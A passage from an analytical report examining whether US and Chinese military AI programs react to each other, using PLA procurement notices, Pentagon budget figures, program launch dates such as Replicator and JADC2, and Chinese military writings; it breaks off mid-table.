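Defense contractors moved quickly as well. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, the military AI company Landship published *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek that promoted the model's low training and deployment costs. That same month, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle, and Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder. PLA officers in early 2025 were therefore hearing about DeepSeek from both salesmen and the country's leader, which is consistent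 with domestic momentum driving the military's requests.

American companies are another useful comparison because they were presumably not reacting to the Pentagon when they adopted Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash had authorized and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and that Airbnb used versions of Qwen for customer support. The House committees concluded that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best.

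A serious objection to using Chinese institutions as the comparison group is that the United States may have influenced them as well. Jamestown found that PLA researchers valued DeepSeek partly because it could run on less advanced Chinese chips and reduce dependence on Western suppliers. American export controls are an obvious reason to want that, and they affect hospitals and local governments too. If export controls raised everyone's demand for DeepSeek, the comparison would subtract their effect from the PLA's figures and understate American influence. The comparison can therefore test whether the Pentagon's contracts had an effect specific to the PLA, but not whether American policy as a whole pushed China towards its own models.

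The notices found so far are therefore enough to reject the claim that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts started the PLA's purchases of language models, but they don't show whether those contracts led the PLA to buy more or to buy sooner. Researchers picked these notices as examples for their own purposes. McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for tighter limits on China's access to American chips, while the House committees were mainly investigating American companies that use Chinese models, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). A handful of examples chosen this way can't be used to work out how many requests the PLA made each month.

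### Did PLA-linked work on Llama lead Meta to help the Pentagon?

In late 2024, the sequence ran in the other direction, from China to the United States. On November 1, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) described how Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, and Reuters published a similar story the same day. On November 4, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defense agencies and contractors.

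This could plausibly be called a reaction. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a model for gathering intelligence from public sources and answering military questions. Meta's license banned military use, but Cheung noted that Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban on the PLA. The license therefore restrained only the users who respected it, including American defense contractors. Once this became public, the ban was hard to defend. Meta also meets the test for awareness, since it had commented for the Reuters story.

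Meta's announcement named more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, and described work that some of them had already begun. Large companies don't usually arrange this in three days that include a weekend, so Meta had almost certainly made the decision before November 1. The news reports could at most have affected the date or wording of the announcement.

Meta may have known about ChatBIT earlier, since the Chinese paper on it had been public for months (Haver dates it to June 2024 and Cheung to March). But the best evidence for a reaction was the three-day gap. If Meta was responding to a paper from the spring or summer, the timing of its November announcement no longer suggests a reaction, and we would need evidence that Meta's managers had read the paper and cared about it.

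Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir and Amazon three days after Meta's announcement, and OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril a month later. Neither company had just seen news reports that PLA researchers were building on its models. In October 2024 the White House had issued a memorandum on AI and national security, partly to speed up adoption by defense and intelligence agencies. A growing government market explains why all three companies moved within about a month, whereas the ChatBIT story could explain only Meta's move.

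Short gaps like this one can also occur by chance. Suppose a timeline contains 20 Chinese events and 10 American ones, scattered at random over two years. In each of the 200 possible pairs, the American event has about a 3 in 730 chance of falling one to three days after the Chinese one. The expected number of such pairs is about 0.8, and the chance of at least one is more than half. A search of a long enough timeline will therefore probably find an apparent quick reaction, even if neither country is responding to the other.

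Meta's decision to publish Llama's weights affected which models the PLA used, and would have done so even if the US military had never used a language model. The PLA hospital used a version of R1 with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. The "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted to run in May 2025 was probably the same model. Without Llama, the hospital and the laboratory would have had to choose something else, such as the smaller version that DeepSeek built on Qwen.

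## What can military budgets show?

A budget covers a whole military for a year, while a procurement notice records a single purchase. Budgets could therefore show, in principle, how much each side's spending changes when the other's does. If the Pentagon reacts to Chinese spending on military AI, it should add more money after a large Chinese increase than after a small one. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship, and the k in Richardson's equations measures how strong the response is.

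To test for an action-reaction dynamic, an analyst needs yearly figures for each side's AI spending, counted the same way, and needs to know how long a decision takes to show up in the budget. The Pentagon publishes enough data to support several AI totals, which differ widely, while Beijing publishes no AI total.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control (the networks that connect sensors and weapons across the services) and another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

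Most of this money was far from certain because the Pentagon wanted Congress to provide it as "mandatory" funding in a reconciliation bill, which is separate from the yearly defense appropriation and can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a bet. The mandatory funding comprises $46.0 billion of the AI request, for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers, and $39.2 billion of the autonomy request, for a program called Drone Dominance. Without it, the AI request shrinks to $12.5 billion and the autonomy request to $14.8 billion.

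The figures for fiscal year 2026 are less complete. At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget* in mid-2025, a reporter asked for the total AI request and how it compared with the year before. A senior official instead gave a figure for autonomy, $13.4 billion, and said this was the first budget with a separate section for autonomy. A Navy official added that AI was spread through many weapon systems.

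Congress later provided about $1.01 trillion for 2026, including $3.9 billion for defenses against drones. But the summary of the 2027 request gives no enacted 2026 figure for AI or autonomy, so growth in these two lines has to be judged by comparing requests. The autonomy request rose fourfold, from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion. Without the Drone Dominance money, it rose only about 10 percent, and even that figure is uncertain because some of the $13.4 billion may also have been mandatory money.

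Press coverage focused on a more dramatic increase. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed the Replicator drone program in late 2025, would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But other offices were already buying drones, so this office's growth greatly overstates the growth in overall drone spending.

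### How the definition changes the total

In 2021 the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reported that budget requests containing AI keywords came to more than $5 billion for research and development, while the Pentagon's own figure was $841 million. It warned that the keyword count could include more than AI, since the budget for a project to put AI on drones might include the cost of the drones, although the software was a much smaller part.

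The same thing happens in the 2027 request, on a larger scale. The sums below assume that the Pentagon's categories don't overlap.

| What counts as military AI | Request for fiscal 2027 | Share of total request |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI methods | $2.2 billion | 0.2% |
| AI and joint command, without the AI Arsenal | $12.5 billion | 0.9% |
| AI and joint command, with the AI Arsenal | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
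| The same, plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% |
| The same, plus defenses against drones | $133.1 billion | 9.2% |

The largest total is about 60 times the smallest. None is simply wrong, but an analyst who used a narrow definition one year and a broad one the next would mistake the change in definition for an enormous build-up.

Spending on whole drones accounts for much of the difference. Of the $13.4 billion for autonomy in the 2026 request, $9.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, including some that a person flies by radio. Only $1.2 billion was for the software and other technology that lets the systems work together. The 2027 plan for Drone Dominance totals $53.6 billion, including defenses against drones. Of that, $16.9 billion is for buying unmanned vehicles, $13.5 billion is for a logistics network to supply them, and $4.5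 billion is for getting autonomous systems to cooperate at scale. In both years, the part that most resembles AI is less than a tenth of the total.

A keyword search can find budget lines that mention autonomy, but someone still has to decide how much of each line to count. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, reported on a search of the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". It found the $13.4 billion spread over 348 lines, an average of about $39 million each. If a $1 billion helicopter program mentions an autonomous landing system, only part of the $1 billion should count.

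Even careful readers can double-count spending when the same figure refers to different things in different documents. In the overview, $20.6 billion is the total for defenses against drones, including $14.4 billion from Drone Dominance. In the slides for the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), $20.6 billion is the amount for drone programs outside Drone Dominance. Adding the overview's $20.6 billion to the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance counts the $14.4 billion twice.

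Some AI spending also has no plausible connection to a rival. The 2026 request included $200 million for automation and AI to help the Pentagon pass a financial audit.

### China publishes no AI line

In March 2026 China announced a defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion), 7 percent more than the year before, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. Governments have no agreed standard for reporting military spending, and China gives less detail than many others. Its 2019 defense white paper divided spending into three categories, personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, and AI spending could be in any of them.

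Some of China's spending on military AI may not appear in its official military budget. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated China's military spending in 2024 at about $314 billion, while the official budget was about $231 billion. SIPRI includes items that Beijing pays for from other parts of the state budget, such as the paramilitary police and military research, and that research could easily include AI.

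The official total also moves too smoothly to reveal much. Growth has stayed in single digits every year since 2016, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026*. AI spending could change a great deal without affecting the total much, so steady growth is weak evidence that Beijing does not react to American programs. Suppose the PLA spends 1 percent of its budget on AI and doubles that amount in a year. The increase adds one percentage point to budget growth if the PLA cuts nothing else, and nothing if it takes the money from tanks.

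Contract awards list some prices, but they cover only part of China's military spending on AI. The listed values that McFaul and colleagues found for 2023 and 2024 come to about 0.1 percent of China's official defense budgets for those years. This total leaves out secret contracts, awards without published prices, the salaries of engineers in the PLA's own laboratories, and computers that a state-owned arms company buys with its own money, so it doesn't show what share of its budget the PLA spends on AI.

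Fedasiuk and colleagues had earlier estimated spending of at least $1.6 billion a year, six times the annual rate implied by these awards. The gap reflects the different ways the two studies calculated their totals, and the PLA almost certainly did not cut its AI spending by five-sixths.

Contract awards understate PLA spending by a proportion that changes with the PLA's publication practices, and outsiders can't correct for this without knowing the true total. The awards could still be a useful proxy if they were too low by the same proportion every year.

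### When a budget names China

American budget documents, unlike Chinese ones, include long written arguments for the spending, many of which mention China. The Department of Defense wrote in its *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* that its request would help to "combat China's unprecedented military buildup". At the 2026 briefing, an official said the budget would provide what the department needed "for the China fight".

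Budget passages that cite China are good evidence of awareness, since the people who drew up the budget plainly had China in mind. They are much weaker evidence that China caused any particular item, because officials wrote them to win money from Congress and used the argument broadly. For example, the $113.3 billion presented as helping counter China's buildup was for shipbuilding, missile defense, munitions and better living conditions for troops.

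The details of the 2027 request are more informative, and they suggest that its AI spending was not a response to any specific Chinese move. The Pentagon introduced the AI Arsenal with the words "To win the AI arms race", but did not name a Chinese program that the supercomputers were meant to match. It justified its AI spending as a whole by citing President Trump's executive order on American dominance in AI.

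On drones, the Pentagon wrote that recent conflicts had shown a "huge gap" between cheap drones and missiles and the expensive systems needed to stop them. It also cited an executive order on drone dominance that Trump signed in June 2025, three months before the Beijing parade. The United States had just fought a 39-day war with Iran, which launched over 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Wars outside the US–China rivalry explain the drone money at least as well as China does. They explain the size of the whole budget less easily, because Trump announced a $1.5 trillion figure for national defense on January 7, 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran began.

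The Pentagon has a budget category aimed at China, the Pacific Deterrence Initiative. Its $11.7 billion is less than 1 percent of the 2027 request. But the category excludes anything the Pentagon could easily move to another part of the world, which presumably rules out most software and small drones. It therefore doesn't measure how much AI spending China prompted.

The best candidate for a reaction in the 2027 overview concerns minerals. The Pentagon wrote that recent Chinese export restrictions had exposed American dependence on a single adversary for processing critical materials, and it asked for $48.8 billion to secure supplies. This ties spending to a specific Chinese action, which the passages on AI do not do. However, the Pentagon was making a case to Congress and may have wanted the money anyway.

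An analyst could learn more from budget documents by following one program over several years. Suppose the Pentagon had planned to buy 100 drones a year, then doubled the order and cited a new Chinese aircraft as the reason. The earlier plan would show roughly how many it would have bought otherwise. If the order stayed at 100 and officials started to mention China only after a congressional committee threatened to cut it, the mention would be evidence of a response to Congress rather than to China.

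### Was the spending too small for an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) used budget figures to argue that there was no AI arms race. He relied on political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by competition between them. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent.

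Scharre cited an outside estimate that put American military AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race.

AI's share of the budget in a single year can't show how fast AI spending is growing, and every new technology starts small. But Wallace's thresholds applied to total military spending, so the argument holds. With AI at 0.7 percent of the budget, AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year to raise the total by 10 percent.

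Scharre repeated the argument in his interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he put AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and said that this was "not even a priority". He said the real priority was the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter, and that the Pentagon had no good internal figure for its AI spending.

Six months later, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and $21.4 billion for the F-35. On those numbers, his comparison is out of date. But the AI total includes the AI Arsenal, a single item in a reconciliation bill. Without it, the AI request is $12.5 billion, which is again below the F-35 request and about 1 percent of the regular budget. Whether AI had become a top priority by his test therefore depended almost entirely on that item.

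The Pentagon's enacted budget grew by 17 percent between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the 2027 request would add another 44 percent. Both increases are well above Wallace's threshold, even allowing for inflation. The result also depends on the measure used, since SIPRI recorded a fall in American military spending for 2025. But AI accounts for only part of the budget growth. Even if the Pentagon had spent nothing on AI and autonomy in 2026, the $112.5 billion requested for them would make up just 11 of the 44 percentage points.

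China's official military budget grew by 7 percent before adjusting for inflation. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, so on official figures Scharre is still right that the US and China are not in an arms race. But his reason is weaker now, because American spending on AI is no longer obviously too small to matter.

In his June 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Scharre still called the AI race "supposed," but he relied on his point about adoption rather than on spending, and added that the two countries' technology was now about equal. Budgets can do little to confirm or refute that.

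Whether there is an arms race is a separate question from whether either side reacts to the other. A country can react to a rival without spending much. Scharre's 2021 article mentions that fears about French work on poison gas helped to prompt Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War. If those fears affected what Germany did, that was a reaction, however little the gas cost. Spending can also rise sharply on both sides because of a common cause, without either side reacting to the other.

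Scharre prefers to call the influence between the two countries a "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. He warns that one side's automation could push the other to automate, so citing him as evidence that American programs have no effect on China misuses his argument.

### What a dose-response test would need

The first requirement for a dose-response test is enough years of data to compare the effects of several budget changes of different sizes. The Pentagon's separate autonomy total covers only the 2026 and 2027 budgets, which gives one year-to-year change. The Pentagon could extend the series by applying its 2027 definitions to older budgets. Outsiders could attempt this with the published justification documents, but they would have to make hundreds of judgments about how much of each line to count.

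The second requirement is a known delay, but recent American budgets suggest that the delay varies. At the 2026 briefing, the official guessed that national defense spending would stay at about $1 trillion in 2027. Trump announced the $1.5 trillion figure about half a year later, and the Pentagon published a detailed request by April. A president can therefore change the total within months, while an aircraft program may take years of planning before it gets its own budget line. The official also expected reconciliation money to arrive sooner than the regular budget for the same year.

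Mandatory money causes another difficulty, because the Pentagon can have up to ten years to spend it. Suppose the Pentagon decides to spend $45 billion on data centers over nine years. If Congress provides the money annually, the budget shows $5 billion a year. If Congress provides it all at once, the budget shows $45 billion in the first year and nothing for the next eight. The plan is the same in both cases, but in the second an analyst would see what looks like a large American response to whatever China did beforehand, followed by a sudden retreat.

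The third requirement is to know what each government believed the other was spending. Beijing can read American budget requests, so the spending China might react to is at least partly public, but nobody outside China can measure how Chinese spending changes in response. American spending changes are public, but they would be reactions to a Chinese AI budget that Washington can only estimate, and the estimates are mostly secret.

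Better American accounting would therefore not be enough to test for a reaction in either direction. A published Chinese AI budget line would provide the missing data on how China responds to American spending. Testing whether American spending responds to China's would still require the estimates that American officials had when they set the budget.

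## Does the timing of program launches show reaction?

Program launches have precise dates, so they are easier to put in order than yearly budgets. But every program has several dates, and the public one may depend on a conference invitation or a planning calendar. When one country announces a drone program a few months after its rival does, the announcement may therefore look like a response even if it isn't one.

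### One program, several dates

Through its Replicator initiative, the Pentagon tried to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other uncrewed systems within two years. Most of the steps can be dated from *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Kathleen Hicks, who led the initiative as deputy secretary of defense, and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
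| An adviser suggests that Hicks make one "big bet" | June 2023 |
| Hicks announces Replicator | August 28, 2023 |
| Hicks approves the first systems | December 2023 |
| Congress passes a budget with over $200 million for it | March 2024 |
| The Pentagon names some of the systems | May 2024 |
| Troops receive the first deliveries | A few weeks later |
| Deadline for fielding thousands | August 2025 |

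Hicks announced Replicator before she had chosen any systems or settled where all the money would come from. Other programs go through years of quiet planning before the public hears of them. An analyst therefore can't subtract a standard delay from the announcement date to work out when a government made a decision.

The funding would also mislead an analyst about the program's timing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from its fiscal 2023 budget to Replicator. That fiscal year began in October 2022, eight months before the adviser made her suggestion. Fielding has no clear date either, since one former official said only hundreds of systems had arrived by the summer of 2025.

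Hicks announced the program on August 28 because she had been invited to speak at a defense industry conference that week. She also wanted to show Congress some progress before fiscal 2025 began, because that year's budget was the Biden administration's last major chance to fund autonomy. Neither reason depends on anything China did that summer.

To test whether Replicator was a reaction to China, an analyst should look at what Hicks and her advisers knew when they made the decision in June and July 2023. The analyst should look for a Chinese reaction starting from August 28, when Hicks announced the program, because her team had kept the plan from leaking.

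### Planning calendars

The Pentagon typically starts working on a budget more than two years before the fiscal year in which it spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so planning for it would have started before October 2024. If a new Chinese weapon had surprised the Pentagon in November 2024, the fiscal 2028 budget would have been the first to account for it from the start. That money arrives in October 2027, almost three years after the surprise.

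The Pentagon can also fund a program faster than the regular budget cycle allows. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* mentions amending a budget request, asking Congress for supplemental funding and moving existing funds. Replicator relied partly on existing funds, and troops received the first systems about a year after the idea came up. A real American reaction could therefore appear anywhere from one to three years after a Chinese move, and an unrelated launch could easily fall within that window by chance.

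China's government and the PLA both plan in five-year cycles. The Communist Party's Central Committee usually issues recommendations in the autumn before a plan begins, and the national legislature approves the full plan the following March. This gives Chinese agencies a reason to start new programs around 2016, 2021 and 2026, whatever Washington is doing. New American administrations publish strategies after taking office. In 2021 the two cycles coincided, when a new US president took office in January and China approved a new plan in March.

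In 2024, China announced its defense budget on March 5 and the Pentagon released its request on March 11. Both governments normally publish these figures in late winter or spring, so the six-day gap is not evidence that one was reacting to the other.

### Four pairs of moves

Each row below pairs an American move with a Chinese one that might have caused it or resulted from it.

| Earlier move | Later move | Stated purpose of the later move | Earliest known origin of the later move | Best rival explanation |
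|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Third Offset Strategy (from November 2014) | China's national AI plan (July 2017) | Make China a world leader in AI by 2030 | A Chinese three-year AI plan from May 2016 | Advances in machine learning |
| US joint command-and-control effort, JADC2 (from about 2019) | PLA's multi-domain precision warfare (2021) | Find and strike weak points in an opponent's forces | PLA thinking from the early 1990s | A response to American networked warfare in general |
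| China's military build-up (over two decades) | US Replicator program (August 2023) | Overcome China's advantage in numbers | A proposal from June 2023, after years of pressure for more drones | Procurement reform and the war in Ukraine |
| Pentagon's AI strategy (January 2026) | China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 (March 2026) | Guide national development, including military modernization | Party recommendations from October 2025 | The planning calendar |

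### The Third Offset Strategy and China's AI plan

The Third Offset Strategy was a Pentagon effort to use automation and unmanned systems to make up for rivals' gains in areas such as cyber operations and electronic warfare. Elsa Kania, writing for the Hoover Institution, concluded that China's reaction to the strategy shaped the PLA's priorities for military innovation.

The PLA had time to react, and Chinese analysts knew about the US Third Offset Strategy. In October 2016, *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) examined their views of it. In February 2017, five months before China published its AI plan, *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017) discussed possible Chinese responses.

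But Kania's claim is about the PLA, and the 2017 plan came from China's civilian government and was mostly about the economy. The White House's October 2016 AI research plan, which Kania (2017) also mentions, is a closer match for the 2017 plan. But it can't explain why China began planning for AI, because Chinese agencies had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016.

Advances in machine learning explain China's 2017 AI plan better than the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy does. AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and governments outside the rivalry were also drawing up AI plans. Canada, which had no reason to respond to the Pentagon, announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China did. The Third Offset might still have affected the plan's military passages or made the PLA take AI more seriously. The PLA's official newspaper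 was writing about an "intelligentized" military revolution by January 2016, after the Third Offset began but before either government released a national AI plan.

The choice of starting date also affects which country seems to be reacting. If an analysis starts in 2014, Chinese interest in AI appears to follow an American strategy. But the Pentagon designed that strategy to offset Chinese and Russian gains, so the United States appears to be reacting if the analysis starts ten years earlier. Wood goes back further and links the PLA's modernization goals to the precision warfare that American forces demonstrated in the 1991 Gulf War.

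### JADC2 and multi-domain precision warfare

JADC2 (Joint All-Domain Command and Control) is the Pentagon's effort to network all its services. Multi-domain precision warfare is a PLA concept for using networks, big data and AI to find the weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them. In January 2023, C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* reported that, according to US officials, China was developing the concept to counter JADC2.

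The official quoted in the article said only that the PLA wanted to find vulnerabilities in "an adversary's operational system" and didn't mention JADC2. Shephard Media's *China's multi-domain warfare concept could outpace US JADC2, warns ex-general* also presented the concept as a response to JADC2, but attributed this only to a general belief, without saying who held it. The Pentagon's 2023 report on China, quoted in Armada International's *MDO With Chinese Characteristics* (2023), did name "the US operational system" as the target, but American forces had such a system long before JADC2.

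The Chinese concept also has older roots. *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (Kim, 2026) traces the PLA's view of war as a contest between systems to the early 1990s. In October 2017, Xi Jinping called for the ability to conduct "all-domain operations" based on information networks, according to NIDS (2022), a research institute of Japan's defense ministry. That was about two years before the Pentagon began using the name JADC2.

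JADC2 did have American predecessors, starting with the US Army's "multi-domain battle". The US Army published its first paper on that idea in October 2016. That same month, the PLA Army held a seminar on all-domain operations with more than 400 participants. Despite the timing, Solen (2020), in *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations*, thought it unlikely that the PLA had held the seminar merely because of the American paper. Participants discussed what the Chinese navy and air force were already doing, and the seminar produced tasks for putting all-domain operations into practice. On the last day of 2015, Xi had also ordered the PLA Army to move toward all-domain operations.

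Solen acknowledges a weakness in his evidence. The Chinese word for "domain" can mean a region of the world as well as a sphere such as air or cyberspace. Xi's 2015 order may have meant that the army should be able to fight abroad, in which case it is weak evidence about the origins of networked warfare across domains. Participants at the 2016 seminar also discussed foreign military theory, so the American paper could have come up.

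Solen found that PLA writers understood the American ideas well but doubted that the Pentagon could carry them out, mainly because its services competed with one another. One writer accused the US Army of promoting multi-domain battle to get more money, thus attributing an American program to domestic momentum. None of Solen's sources discussed how to counter the idea, though he notes that the PLA may have done so in private. The sources also date from 2020 or earlier, and the PLA could have become more worried by 2021.

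The PLA's concept of breaking up the networks that American forces depend on is probably a reaction to American networked warfare. The case that it is a reaction to JADC2 in particular is weak, because the PLA would have wanted to break up those networks even if the Pentagon had never started JADC2. A PLA document that changed the concept to exploit something new in JADC2 would make that case much stronger.

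### Replicator and China's numbers

American officials said explicitly that they wanted Replicator to counter China. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes Hicks as saying at the launch that the program would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people. The chairman of a U.S. House subcommittee gave the same reason at a hearing that October.

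This concern predated the program. In a May 2023 speech published by the Department of Defense, Hicks argued that the United States must respond urgently to China's military modernization. The head of American forces in the Pacific had also asked for cheap autonomous systems before she chose them.

Hicks and Sherman call competition with the PLA their primary motivation, but their account also gives good evidence for domestic momentum. The adviser who proposed the "big bet" in June 2023 wanted a quick success that would change how the whole Pentagon bought technology, and first presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse". Hicks chose drones only afterwards. She had watched the services resist unmanned aircraft for more than a decade and seen the Navy turn a planned surveillance and strike drone into a refueling tanker.

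Hicks might well have tried to reform procurement even without China's build-up, but she would have had less reason to choose thousands of drones suited to the Pacific. The build-up therefore probably affected what the program bought. It is a weaker explanation for when the program began, because China had been building ships and missiles for two decades.

Replicator is the best-supported reaction of the four, but nothing in the public record ties it to a Chinese AI program. The United States turned to autonomy because China had more ships and missiles. Similarly, the PLA is probably interested in AI for sonar because of American submarines.

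### Ukraine as a common cause

Officials also credited the war in Ukraine. In September 2023, Hicks spoke of "building on what we've seen in Ukraine" (Department of Defense, *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative*, 2023). In a London speech the following year, she said the war had accelerated the use of cheap autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon had embraced this trend through Replicator (Department of Defense, *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*, 2024). Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 such systems a month.

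The first purchases support her. Two of the systems the Pentagon named, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, were also in an aid package it announced for Ukraine in February 2023, four months before the idea for Replicator came up. Hicks wanted large numbers of weapons quickly because of China, but the war in Ukraine helps explain why she thought cheap drones could meet that need. However, the Pentagon kept most of the systems secret, and those may be less like Ukraine's.

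The war in Ukraine could also have influenced China, where the PLA had requested software to translate Ukrainian documents. But both militaries were interested in drone swarms before the full-scale war began in February 2022. The PLA was ordering "drone swarm targets" in 2020, and the Pentagon had funded swarm projects before that. The war is therefore less likely to explain their interest in drones than their purchases of cheaper drones in much larger numbers.

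A drone's requirements can help show whether the war in Ukraine or the US–China rivalry prompted an order. Fiber-optic drones spread on the Ukrainian front in 2024 because they are guided through a long cable, a connection that jammers can't cut. If the American and Chinese militaries both began ordering them soon afterwards, the war would explain those orders better than the rivalry would. Operations in the Pacific require longer range, and the Congressional Research Service asked whether Replicator's systems could fly or sail far enough to be useful there. A Pentagon order for a drone that can cross hundreds of miles of ocean would therefore point to China.

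In 2024 the Pentagon chose defenses against small drones for Replicator's next round. Hicks and Sherman attribute this choice to different causes: attacks by Iran and its proxies, the war in Ukraine, and unexplained drones over American bases.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy and China's five-year plan

China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026, two months after the Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum. The memorandum did not prompt the plan. A new plan was due because the previous one ended in 2025, and the Central Committee had already published its recommendations in October 2025. The previous plan had also called for faster intelligentization.

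The memorandum could still have influenced the final text. An analyst could check for passages on military AI in the March plan that were not in the October recommendations. But a full plan is always much longer than the recommendations, so an added passage would be weak evidence unless it addressed something specific in the American strategy.

In the other direction, the Pentagon reported to Congress in December 2025 that Chinese language models were catching up with American ones, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. The memorandum followed within weeks. However, the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce commercial language models, earlier that December and signed its contracts with the American labs the summer before, so the memorandum extended an effort that was well under way. President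 Trump had also made American dominance in AI a national policy in January 2025. That is a domestic explanation for the strategy, but not one entirely separate from China, because dominance is relative to other countries.

### A three-day gap in July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. On July 26, Premier Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with a plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a new international organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe the Trump administration's turn away from AI regulation and then write that "Beijing's response came on July 26, 2025".

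The National Institute for Public Policy published their paper in July 2026. Dodge had also co-written the institute's earlier critique of the action-reaction idea with Trachtenberg and Payne. The 2026 paper cites a CNBC article whose headline said only that China released its plan "days after" the United States. According to a closing note, the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of the paper and the authors edited it, so the word "response" may not reflect much thought about causes.

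Both governments had set their dates in advance. Shanghai has hosted the conference every year since 2018, and the organizers had announced the 2025 dates before the White House published its plan. The American date came from an order that Trump signed on January 23, 2025, which gave officials 180 days, until July 22, to produce an action plan. The three-day gap would therefore have been about the same if the two governments had ignored each other.

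Li's proposals could still have been partly a reaction. His staff had three days to adjust the speech and several months to respond to earlier American moves, such as Vice President Vance's speech against AI regulation in February. An earlier draft would show whether they changed anything. But Dodge and Hochberg call the substance of the proposals "familiar", and Xi had announced a global AI governance initiative in October 2023, when the United States had a different president and policy. A diplomatic proposal is also poor evidence about why the PLA buys weapons.

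### Stronger reaction or greater openness?

Replicator is much better documented than either Chinese program that was supposedly a reaction to an American one. Hicks explained her reasons in speeches, Congress held a hearing, and she later published a history that names the advisers and dates the meetings. No comparable account exists for multi-domain precision warfare. This difference in openness can make American reactions look more common than Chinese ones even if they aren't.

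Suppose each country has 20 military AI programs, and 10 of them are reactions to the other country. American officials name China in eight of their 10 reactions, and also in five of their other 10 programs because naming China helps them get funding. Chinese officials name the United States in one of their 10 reactions and in none of their other programs. An analyst who counts public statements would find 13 American reactions and one Chinese reaction, although the true number is 10 on each side.

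Openness clearly explains some of the imbalance in the four cases, but the cases can't show whether the United States also reacts more strongly than China. Comparing the strength of their reactions requires evidence that doesn't depend on officials explaining their decisions, such as changes to schedules or orders for specific countermeasures.

Replicator's launch on August 28, 2023 offers a chance to look for such evidence on the Chinese side. It surprised even people in the American defense industry, and Chinese state television covered it within days. The coverage shows awareness but doesn't show that the PLA changed any plans. CSET's collection of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 spans the launch, so researchers could count requests for defenses against drone swarms in the months before and after it. The war in Ukraine was probably raising demand for such defenses throughout the period,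 so a sudden rise in requests that autumn would be better evidence of a reaction to Replicator than steady growth, especially if the requests described features of the American systems.

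## What do Chinese military writings, papers and patents reveal about American influence?

Chinese officers and defense engineers write a great deal for one another, and some of this writing explains why they think the PLA needs AI. CSET researchers studied 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 and argued for reading such work alongside official plans and public statements. In their view, plans are poor indicators of what gets developed, and skeptics can dismiss public statements as "cheap talk". But most of the Chinese writers don't decide what the PLA buys, and they may be writing to advance their careers or secure budgets.

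### Who writes these texts

The table lists texts from most to least authoritative. Orders and operational regulations rank above any text listed, but the PLA keeps most of them secret.

| Type of text | Who writes it | Why they write it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
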